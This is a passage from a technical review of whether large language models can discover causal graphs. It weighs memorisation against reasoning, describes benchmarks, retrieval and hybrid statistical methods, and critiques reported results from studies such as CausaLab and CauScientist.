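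The conjecture is hard to test. Proving it would mean tracing each fact to the training text and showing that repeating the fact was the best way to predict that text, which Zečević and colleagues consider infeasible or nearly so. Feng and colleagues' word counts are a partial substitute. Many of the links in the new lung graph were not new, and doctors had written a great deal about COVID-19 by the end of 2021, so GPT-4's nine correct arrows on that graph may not count much against the conjecture.

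Zečević and colleagues also tried invented words. They told GPT-4 that one imaginary thing causes a second, which causes a third, and asked what followed. It answered all six questions correctly, compared with four out of five about rising temperatures and melting ice. It can't have remembered the answers, but the prompts supplied every link, so it was inferring from stated causes rather than discovering them.

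Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) take a stricter position in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*. They argue that a language model's output should play no part in deciding whether an edge exists or which way it points. In their view, causal discovery means finding unknown relationships, so a model has not discovered that a gene causes a disease if it is repeating a claim from its prompt or training text.

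Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it, while a causal graph makes each variable depend only on its direct causes. In a sentence about rain, wet ground and people walking carefully, the model uses the rain when it predicts the walking, although the wet ground is the only direct cause. But this doesn't show that a model can't represent the causal relationship, because, as they acknowledge, any probability distribution over a sequence can be written as a product of word-by-word predictions. A model that uses the rain can still learn that rain makes no difference once the ground is wet.

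On the other side are researchers who value models as a source of background knowledge. Kıcıman and others, who tested models on the Tübingen pairs, see them as a way to get causal knowledge that would otherwise have to come from a human expert. Darvariu and colleagues make a similar case, but recommend treating the model's answers as evidence that data can overrule. They asked whether A causes B, B causes A or neither, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer. They then built a graph from the highest-rated edges, up to the true number of edges in the network. The table shows the average SHD, where lower is better, with the score of an empty graph added:

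| Network | Random edges | Models alone | Strength of association in the data | Both | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 12.6 | 7.5–9.3 | 7.0 | 6.2–6.6 | 8 |
| Child | 45.3 | 43.1–46.9 | 25.7 | 23.5–31.1 | 25 |
| Insurance | 92.1 | 79.6–84.6 | 68.5 | 56.0–63.4 | 52 |

The ranges cover three models. On Child, none of the models alone did much better than random guessing, and two did slightly worse. The models helped most when combined with data, because a measure of association can show that two variables are related but not which one is the cause. But none of the combinations beat an empty graph on Insurance. Darvariu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen these networks in training, so the models' knowledge may be less useful for a new problem.

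Wu and colleagues object that adding a model's opinion to a score for the data mixes quantities that are not comparable. The objection applies to careless versions of the method. If the model's answers are turned into proper probabilities, Bayes' rule says to do exactly this:

log P(graph | data) = log P(data | graph) + log P(graph) + a constant

The first term on the right measures how well the graph fits the data, and the second represents the background knowledge. With more records, the first term grows and the second does not, so the data will eventually outweigh a wrong belief that conflicts with them. But they can never correct a wrong belief about direction if both directions fit equally well, as with smoking and bronchitis in the Asia network. Wu and colleagues' warning therefore matters most for questions about direction, which is where Darvariu and colleagues find language models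 most useful.

Wu and colleagues allow a language model to help with the search for a graph, as long as a statistical score determines the final result. Their own method gives the model more influence than that. Before the search begins, the model removes pairs of variables that it rates as very unlikely to be causally related. If it wrongly removes a pair, the search can't restore the edge, so the model's output rather than the score determines that the edge is absent.

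The best argument for using models is that most studies combine familiar variables with new ones, as Srivastava and colleagues point out, so a model that had only memorised established facts could still fill in part of the graph. But the scientist needs to know which part to trust, and a score on Asia doesn't show which part that is, because every edge in that network may be familiar to the model.

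Neither side has much evidence about links that were unknown when a model was trained. Feng and colleagues cite a finding by Romanou and others that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on causal questions about events after January 2022 than about earlier ones. They also cite Kıcıman and others, who found that GPT-4, given part of the Tübingen table, could reproduce 61% of the rest. The high scores Kıcıman and others reported on the Tübingen pairs may therefore partly reflect memory of the dataset, although a model can remember what is in the table without knowing which variable is the cause.

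### Tests that are harder to remember

A model can't recall a graph that is newer than its training data, but it can still use general knowledge. This safeguard lasts only until newer models are trained. Srivastava and colleagues' four graphs were public before the release of GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, which they also tested. GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same as the older GPT-4, so the chance to see the graphs seems to have made little difference. The researchers still recommend collecting new graphs every year. A test of discovery in Wu and colleagues' sense would also require the links themselves to be new, and experts would need some other way to establish them, such as an experiment.

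Renaming the variables takes less work. Replacing them with letters or invented words prevents recall, but it also stops the model from using general knowledge. Rewording them keeps their meaning but may not hide the network. A model that knows the Asia network could easily recognise a list that includes recent travel, smoking, tuberculosis and "either disease", however it is worded. Rewording would work better for a network like Alarm, where a model may remember the published abbreviations. If the score fell sharply after rewording, that would suggest the model had relied on those abbreviations.

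*CausalArena* holds back part of the test instead. It contains 1,200 simulated systems, of which 1,000 are abstract, 100 represent everyday operations and 100 follow scientific formulas. Half of each group is public, and the other half stays private for scoring and will be released in stages. New systems can be added under the same rules. The immediate reason for holding systems back is that neural networks that learn causal discovery from simulated data can do well on a test because they trained on similar systems, even if they never saw the same ones.

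None of the 18 methods in its first results is a language model, but the 100 operational systems would be suitable for testing one. They have 17 to 25 variables with meaningful names and a stated reason for each edge. In one system, wildfire smoke passes from the outdoor air through a leaky house and its air filter, and affects the occupant's symptoms. The creators do not assume that these subjects are new to a pretrained model, so withholding the graphs would prevent a model from recalling them, but it could still use its general knowledge.

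Using these systems to test language models poses a further difficulty, because AI agents helped draft the graphs and language models helped review them. A model might therefore predict an edge because another model with similar training had proposed or approved it. A test of language models would need at least some private graphs that people had drawn without AI help.

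## Adding descriptions, data and experiments

A researcher who asks a language model for help with a causal graph would rarely give it only variable names. They could also explain the variables, attach articles or measurements, or let the model run experiments. Each addition changes what a test measures, even if the question and the graph stay the same.

| Added to the variable names | What the model must also do |
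|---|---|
| Clearer names or definitions | Apply what it knows to the right variable |
| Descriptions that hint at causes | Read the hints |
| Passages from published research | Judge what the passages imply about a direct link |
| Raw records | Count cases and test for independence without tools |
| Records and statistical software | Choose suitable tests and interpret the results |
| The ability to intervene | Decide which experiment to run next and when to stop |

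### Clearer names and background knowledge

Zhou and colleagues report that clearer variable names, such as "Visiting to Asia" instead of "Asia", raised F1 and accuracy for most models. The new names made almost no difference on Water and Mildew, which contain codes such as "S2548" that encyclopedias do not explain. A doctor asked whether "Asia" causes tuberculosis would also need to know what the word meant, so a low score with the original names may be a poor measure of causal judgement.

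The wording of the question also mattered. When Zhou and colleagues replaced "Does Var. A cause Var. B?" with "Does Var. A influence Var. B?", the GPT models' accuracy fell from 83% to 60% and their average SHD rose from 179 to 611.

Adding background knowledge from Wikipedia and similar sites had mixed results. Across the 13 networks in the published comparison, the average F1 fell from 0.26 with names only to 0.25 with background knowledge. F1 rose on five networks and fell on eight. Zhou and colleagues report that the GPT models improved on every network while most open models did not. They suggest that the longer prompts confused the open models.

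They also conclude that background knowledge helps when variable names are clear but not when they are obscure. The averages do not fit this conclusion well, because the largest gain, from 0.15 to 0.21, was on Mildew, which they give as an example of a network with meaningless names.

The same table probably contains a misprint for Barley, where background knowledge appears to raise the SHD from 76 to 1,528. The models' accuracy with names only was 40%, which implies about 1,360 errors among the 2,256 ordered pairs, not 76.

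### Descriptions that give away the graph

Patel and colleagues used three levels of description. The first gives only the names of the variables in the Asia network. The second adds each variable's role and a brief description. The third adds causal hints and information about confounding, which they acknowledge makes parts of the graph "approximately recoverable".

GPT-4.1-mini's F1 rose from 0.293 at the first level to 0.842 at the third, while the larger GPT-4.1's rose from 0.706 to 0.824. These scores count an "uncertain" answer as half an error. GPT-5.2 scored close to 1.00.

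The gain for GPT-4.1-mini shows that it can use hints, but not that it can work out causes. At the first level the model has to rely on what it knows about chest disease or remembers of the Asia network, while at the third it can read part of the answer. The two GPT-4.1 models' scores were far apart on the first task and almost equal on the second, so the larger model's advantage came mostly from knowledge or memory. Several of the weaker models still drew an arrow from smoking to breathlessness even when the description explained that the effect was indirect.

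Patel and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using small networks, but they tested only the small Asia network. Their results therefore can't support their claim that methods suited to small graphs can become counterproductive on large ones.

Descriptions can also reveal the graph indirectly. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, a language model wrote the variable descriptions after seeing the true graph, but was told not to state any of its links. The paper rightly treats the results as an upper limit on what descriptions could contribute, because a researcher with a new problem has no true graph to base them on.

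### Passages from the medical literature

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two graphs that experts had drawn. One has 11 variables and concerns the energy that children with cerebral palsy use when walking, and the other has eight and concerns how their gait changes after surgery.

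The collection contained more than 2,500 articles but excluded the two that published the graphs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered a question about each pair of variables by choosing from three possible answers, and the prompt included definitions. The simplest retrieval method supplied passages, RAPTOR could also supply summaries, and HippoRAG 2 and LightRAG first organised the articles into a network of linked concepts. The last row is calculated from the number of edges in each graph.

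| Method | Walking energy, F1 | SHD | Gait after surgery, F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.55 | 28 | 0.71 | 12 |
| Passages only | 0.62 | 18 | 0.48 | 16 |
| RAPTOR | 0.83 | 12 | 0.62 | 15 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0.79 | 13 | 0.61 | 12 |
| LightRAG | 0.79 | 15 | 0.63 | 14 |
| No edges | 0 | 30 | 0 | 16 |

Retrieval helped a great deal on the first graph and not at all on the second. Batool and colleagues leave the reason open, but the published precision and recall suggest one. On walking energy, the model without articles found 17 of the 30 true edges and added 15 false ones. With RAPTOR it found 29 and added 11, so the articles mainly supplied edges it had missed. On gait after surgery, the model had already found 15 of the 16 true edges without articles, so retrieval could do little except lead it to drop some of its 11 false ones. Medical articles are better for suggesting links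 than for ruling them out, because they report many associations and indirect effects and seldom state that one variable has no direct effect on another.

Adding passages did not always help either. With the simplest method, precision and recall on walking energy were highest with 20 passages and fell with 30.

Letting the model consult the literature is a fairer test of practical use than a names-only prompt, since a researcher would consult it too. However, the test does not fully distinguish between drawing conclusions from the literature and copying the answer. Leaving out the two source articles prevents the model from reading the graphs there, but later articles in the collection may repeat their conclusions.

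### Pasting records into a prompt

Zhou and colleagues report that on small and medium networks, the GPT models did clearly better with names and simulated records, usually 500 rows, than with names alone. On large networks, the records brought no clear gain. Records helped more than background knowledge did, and the two together worked best.

Pasted records are still a poor test of discovery from data. The first round of PC on Asia needs a table of counts for each of the 28 pairs of variables, which means sorting 500 patients into four groups 28 times, or 14,000 steps. Later rounds hold other variables fixed and need more tables. A computer does this in a fraction of a second, but a language model without tools has to do it by reading, so a failure may show only that it can't count thousands of entries reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not take in more than seven columns of 500 values, so even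 Asia's eight were too many.

Success would also be hard to interpret, because the prompt still contains the variable names. Shuffling each column separately would be a simple control, since it keeps the share of smokers and of bronchitis patients the same but destroys every relationship between the variables. If a model scored as well with shuffled records as with real ones, it was not using those relationships. Without such a control, it is hard to tell what the GPT models gained from the records. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models depend on the meaning of names and not on numerical distributions, which is hard to reconcile with records helping more than background knowledge.

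Letting a model run code removes the counting problem and tests whether it can choose an analysis and interpret the output. On QRData, running code helped GPT-4 far more with statistical questions than with causal ones. Putting the numbers in the prompt instead would have hidden this difference, because a model that can't do the arithmetic fails both kinds of question.

### Giving the model's edges to PC

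Another option is to let a language model supply background knowledge and an algorithm handle the records. Srivastava and colleagues first had GPT-4 draw a graph by breadth-first search. They then ran PC with two changes:

1. PC could not delete a link that GPT-4 had proposed, even if a test found the two variables independent.
2. Links that GPT-4 had proposed kept its direction, and PC then oriented the others by its usual rules.

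They ran this on the four recent graphs described earlier, with simulated non-linear data and two independence tests. Fisher's test looks for linear relationships, while the kernel test can also detect others. The table shows F1:

| Graph | Variables | GPT-4 alone | PC, Fisher | Both, Fisher | PC, kernel | Both, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, lungs | 11 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
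| Alzheimer's | 11 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Swedish buses | 11 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

On every graph, at least one of the two combinations beat both GPT-4 and PC. On the Alzheimer's graph with Fisher's test, F1 rose from PC's 0.51 to 0.66. On the 63-variable graph it rose from 0.04 to 0.07, which amounts to finding about ten of the 138 true edges.

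Some of the improvement comes from pooling two lists of edges. The published precision and recall for the Alzheimer's graph imply that GPT-4 alone drew 13 arrows, of which nine were right, while the combination with Fisher's test drew 26, of which 15 were right. The six extra correct arrows raised F1, but the total number of errors went from 14 (four false arrows and ten missed edges) to 15. The kernel version reduced the total to 12, so in that case the data made the graph more accurate overall.

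Since PC can't remove GPT-4's mistakes, Srivastava and colleagues also tried deleting some edges afterwards. This lowered F1 on all three smaller graphs, and they conclude that it is better to keep the edges. However, they describe deleting the edges with the lowest p-values first. In a test for independence, a low p-value is evidence that a link exists, so this would delete the best-supported edges first. If the description is accurate, the experiment doesn't show that deleting the least-supported edges would lower F1.

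*From Query Tools to Causal Architects* (Ban, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a less strict way to use a model's statements. Given the statement that smoking causes breathlessness, the method requires a path of arrows from smoking to breathlessness, direct or indirect. In the Asia network, the path through bronchitis already meets this requirement, so the statement adds no false arrow. The requirement can be hard, meaning the algorithm must satisfy it unless it conflicts with another, or soft, meaning strong evidence in the data can outweigh it. The soft version is safer because a false statement under the hard version forces at least one false arrow into the graph.

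### Letting the data reject a suggestion

CauScientist gives the data a veto. Peng, Chen and colleagues start from either a language model's graph or a statistical algorithm's, whichever fits the data better. The model then proposes one change at a time, and a program accepts it only if it lowers this score:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + k × ln(N)

The log-likelihood measures how well the graph predicts the records, k is the number of probabilities the graph needs, and N is the number of records. Suppose the model suggests an arrow from smoking to breathlessness in the Asia network. Breathlessness already has two direct causes, so its table needs four probabilities, and a third cause would double that to eight. With 5,000 records, the penalty rises by 4 × ln(5,000), or about 34. Smoking makes no difference to breathlessness once the diseases are known, so the better fit would typically offset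 only about 4 of those 34 points, and the program would reject the arrow. In practice, it rejected about half of all valid suggestions from the two Qwen models.

The results depend heavily on the starting algorithm. AVICI, a neural network trained on simulated systems, made 19.4 errors on average on Alarm, and the full method with Qwen3-32B made 17.8. Qwen3-32B alone made 61.8. The paper reports the drop from 61.8 to 17.8 as 44.0%, but 44.0 is the number of errors removed, and the drop is 71%. Most of it came from AVICI, since Qwen's suggestions removed only 1.6 more errors. They helped more on Asia, where they reduced AVICI's errors from 3.4 to 0.4.

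With FCI, a relative of PC that allows for unmeasured common causes, the combination did worse than the language model alone on the two smallest networks. Qwen3-32B drew a perfect graph for Cancer without data, but the combination averaged 1.2 errors. On Asia, the combination averaged 2.2 errors, compared with 1.4 for Qwen3-32B alone. It did better than Qwen3-32B alone on the two larger networks, with 21.8 errors compared with 25.4 on Child and 31.2 compared with 61.8 on Alarm. A veto based on fit can therefore admit false arrows as well as exclude them.

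The paper's largest gain, from an F1 of 0.33 to 0.87 on Cancer, has a doubtful starting point. FCI's precision of 0.20 and recall of 1.00 would mean that it drew all 20 possible arrows, including both directions for every pair, which is impossible in a causal graph.

Peng, Chen and colleagues also gave every method data from interventions on each variable. These data reveal causal directions that observation can't, so they could settle questions like whether smoking causes bronchitis. Most practical uses of PC lack data that could settle such questions.

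*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* uses statistical tests to decide which variables may be linked, and a language model to help decide the directions of the links. The model lists arrows that must or must not exist. This is done five times, and only answers that appear in all five lists count. A required arrow has no effect if the tests have already removed the link. A program then looks for a graph that fits the model's directions and as many of the independence results as possible, discarding the least certain results first.

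The table gives F1 on random graphs with names taken from CauseNet, using a majority-vote version of PC:

| Variables | Model alone | PC | PC with model's directions | Argumentation | Argumentation with model's directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The model's directions improved both methods at every size, but much less with 10 or 15 variables than with five. At 15 variables, plain PC used the same directions slightly better than the more elaborate method.

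The data correct the model less here than the design suggests. They can block an arrow by removing the link, but once the program accepts a direction, it discards independence results to keep it. When the model's statements were poor and the statistical results were good, adding the statements lowered F1 by an average of 0.12. With names only, the worst average loss was 0.01, so richer descriptions made poor statements more harmful as well as making good ones more common.

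### Predicting well without the whole graph

Experiments provide evidence that variable names and observations cannot. For example, an intervention can show whether smoking causes bronchitis or the reverse, which no number of patient records could determine.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, put models in a simulated laboratory where they could intervene. A crystal has properties such as temperature and pressure, which affect one another and its resonance frequency. The rules are random in each task, so knowledge of physics doesn't help. In the standard version, each property is a base value plus a weighted sum of its direct causes:

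X = b + w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + ...

The model receives a few initial measurements. It can then change the base value of one property at a time on a test crystal and see what happens to the others, but it can't set the frequency. It must then predict the frequency of a second crystal that follows the same rules, and write down the graph and the frequency equation. Networks have three to seven variables, including the frequency. For a network of n variables, the standard allowance is two initial measurements and 4(n − 1) interventions.

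The most striking result comes from a version with six variables and different allowances. These are the scores of GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting:

| Evidence | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 measurements | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 20 interventions | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 5 measurements, up to 20 interventions | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

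Given only measurements, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency almost every time but reported less than a third of the edges. Yang, Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can predict well without understanding the mechanism. However, every edge that GPT-5.2 reported was correct, and it found all the edges into the frequency. It missed only edges among the other properties.

The prediction task did not require those links. The second crystal's other properties are visible, so the model only needs an equation that connects them to the frequency. Someone at the chest clinic could likewise predict breathlessness from a patient's diseases without knowing whether smoking causes bronchitis. The result is a good reason not to measure causal discovery by prediction. It is weaker evidence of poor reasoning, because omitting an edge may be the most honest answer when the measurements leave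 its direction open.

Allowing interventions raised the F1 score from 0.47 to 0.80, which shows that GPT-5.2 could choose useful experiments and learn from them. Correct predictions fell by only about six tasks out of 50.

The middle row is probably misleading. In a similar test with four variables and three interventions, GPT-5.2 predicted every frequency correctly, but its F1 for the edges into the frequency was 0.32. It could hardly have done that with an equation that was usually wrong, so it probably worked out the equation but did not record it properly. The claim that models struggle with interventions alone is therefore doubtful for GPT-5.2.

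### How many graphs were left?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many graphs remained possible after a model's own interventions, using an extension of Markov equivalence to experiments. For GPT-5.2, an average of 1.48 graphs remained with three variables and 3.62 with four. By this measure, the model often stopped before it had enough evidence to identify a single graph.

But GPT-5.2 also recovered all 50 of the three-variable graphs exactly. If it had been guessing among the remaining candidates, the chance of getting every graph right would have been well under one in a thousand. The count of remaining candidates probably doesn't reflect all the information the model could use, such as the exact numbers in the equations.

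On the standard tasks, GPT-5.2's recall fell from 1.00 with three variables to 0.70 with seven, and its precision fell from 1.00 to 0.86. The kind of subject, the style of the names and the rules stayed the same, and the number of interventions allowed grew with the network. This is cleaner evidence than any comparison between Cancer and Win95PTS that size makes causal discovery harder, although the larger networks also had more edges per variable, and seven variables is still very few.

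### Stopping too soon

The smaller GPT-5-mini usually left about half of its interventions unused, whether it succeeded or failed, so unused interventions alone do not explain its failures. A better sign of failure was that its final equation often contradicted measurements it already had. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues had the model check its hypothesis against its own data, correct predictions on four-variable tasks rose from 48% to 60%.

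Giving GPT-5-mini a set of well-chosen interventions raised its correct predictions on the same tasks much further, to 90%, but lowered its F1 for the graph from 0.79 to 0.73. Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that good experimental data can't replace choosing the experiments. But the model may have used the extra data mainly to solve the frequency equation, since that was the stated goal.

In another variation, they added squared terms to the equations. GPT-5-mini could still find many of the causes, and F1 for the graph fell only to 0.74. But it was much worse at working out their effects, and its share of correct predictions halved to 24%.

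The instructions made the task harder than necessary by requiring models to derive the frequency equation through "causal reasoning" instead of fitting it to the data. Once a model knows the direct causes, fitting is the normal way to find the weights. Models also had to move around a simulated room and operate equipment through menus, so some failures may have little to do with the ability to find causes.

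### Noisy experiments and statistical tools

CausaLab's standard tasks have no random noise, so one intervention shows exactly which properties respond. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, used linear systems with random variation, where a model must separate an effect from chance. It could observe the system, force variables to chosen values a limited number of times, and submit a graph. The averages over six levels of difficulty were:

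| Method | F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|
| PC, with a simple rule for choosing interventions | 0.43 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.32 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.23 | 9.3 |
| Random graph | 0.24 | not given |

GPT-5.4 scored no better than a random graph. The random graph's score is high because the networks are dense, and it fell to 0.17 in a version with fewer edges. PC drew few arrows, most of them correct, while the language models drew too many. Deb and colleagues present the results as a check on the benchmark rather than a judgment of the models.

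Their results look very different from GPT-5.2's 0.80 in CausaLab. Noise is a likely reason, since a model without statistical tools can't easily determine whether a change in a number is larger than chance would produce.

Two studies disagree on how much such tools help. Deb and colleagues found that access to them often made models leave links undecided instead of running more useful interventions. Liu, Peng and Shen (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, found that basic statistical tools substantially improved several model families, while advanced tools added little for models that lacked the simpler skills. The tasks in *Causal Discovery Bench* also include estimating effect sizes, which may explain part of the difference.

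Liu, Peng and Shen traced 94.4% of the errors they could attribute in linear systems, and 84.5% in non-linear systems, to the design of the experiments. They traced the rest to reasoning from the results. But they also report that in 80% of the linear cases with stored observations, the model already had enough data to identify the direct causes and failed to use that data to build an estimate. That sounds more like a failure of analysis than of experimental design, so the 94.4% depends on where they draw the line between the two.

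Unlike Roy and Parbhoo's method, these tests give the model a response from an outside source. They are also hard to pass from memory, because the answer doesn't exist until the program generates the system.

### Running the software without supplying the edges

*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues against using a language model's opinion as evidence at all. It proposes that an agent should inspect the data, explain each method's assumptions and help interpret the graph, but should not supply edges, directions or prior probabilities. The causal-learn+ platform implements this approach, and the paper demonstrates it on data about the "Big Five" personality traits.

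This approach lets a reader trace every arrow to data, a stated assumption or a named expert, but it gives up the help with arrow directions that raised PC's F1 from 0.60 to 0.80 on small graphs. An expert, if one is available, can supply those directions instead, but may also be wrong.

An agent of this kind also needs a different test, because its graph would come from an algorithm such as PC, and F1 would mostly measure the algorithm and the data. A better test would give the agent datasets that violate the assumptions of common methods and check whether it flags the violations. The Asia network would be a good start, because its "either disease" variable breaks one of PC's assumptions, and a competent assistant should warn the user before running PC.
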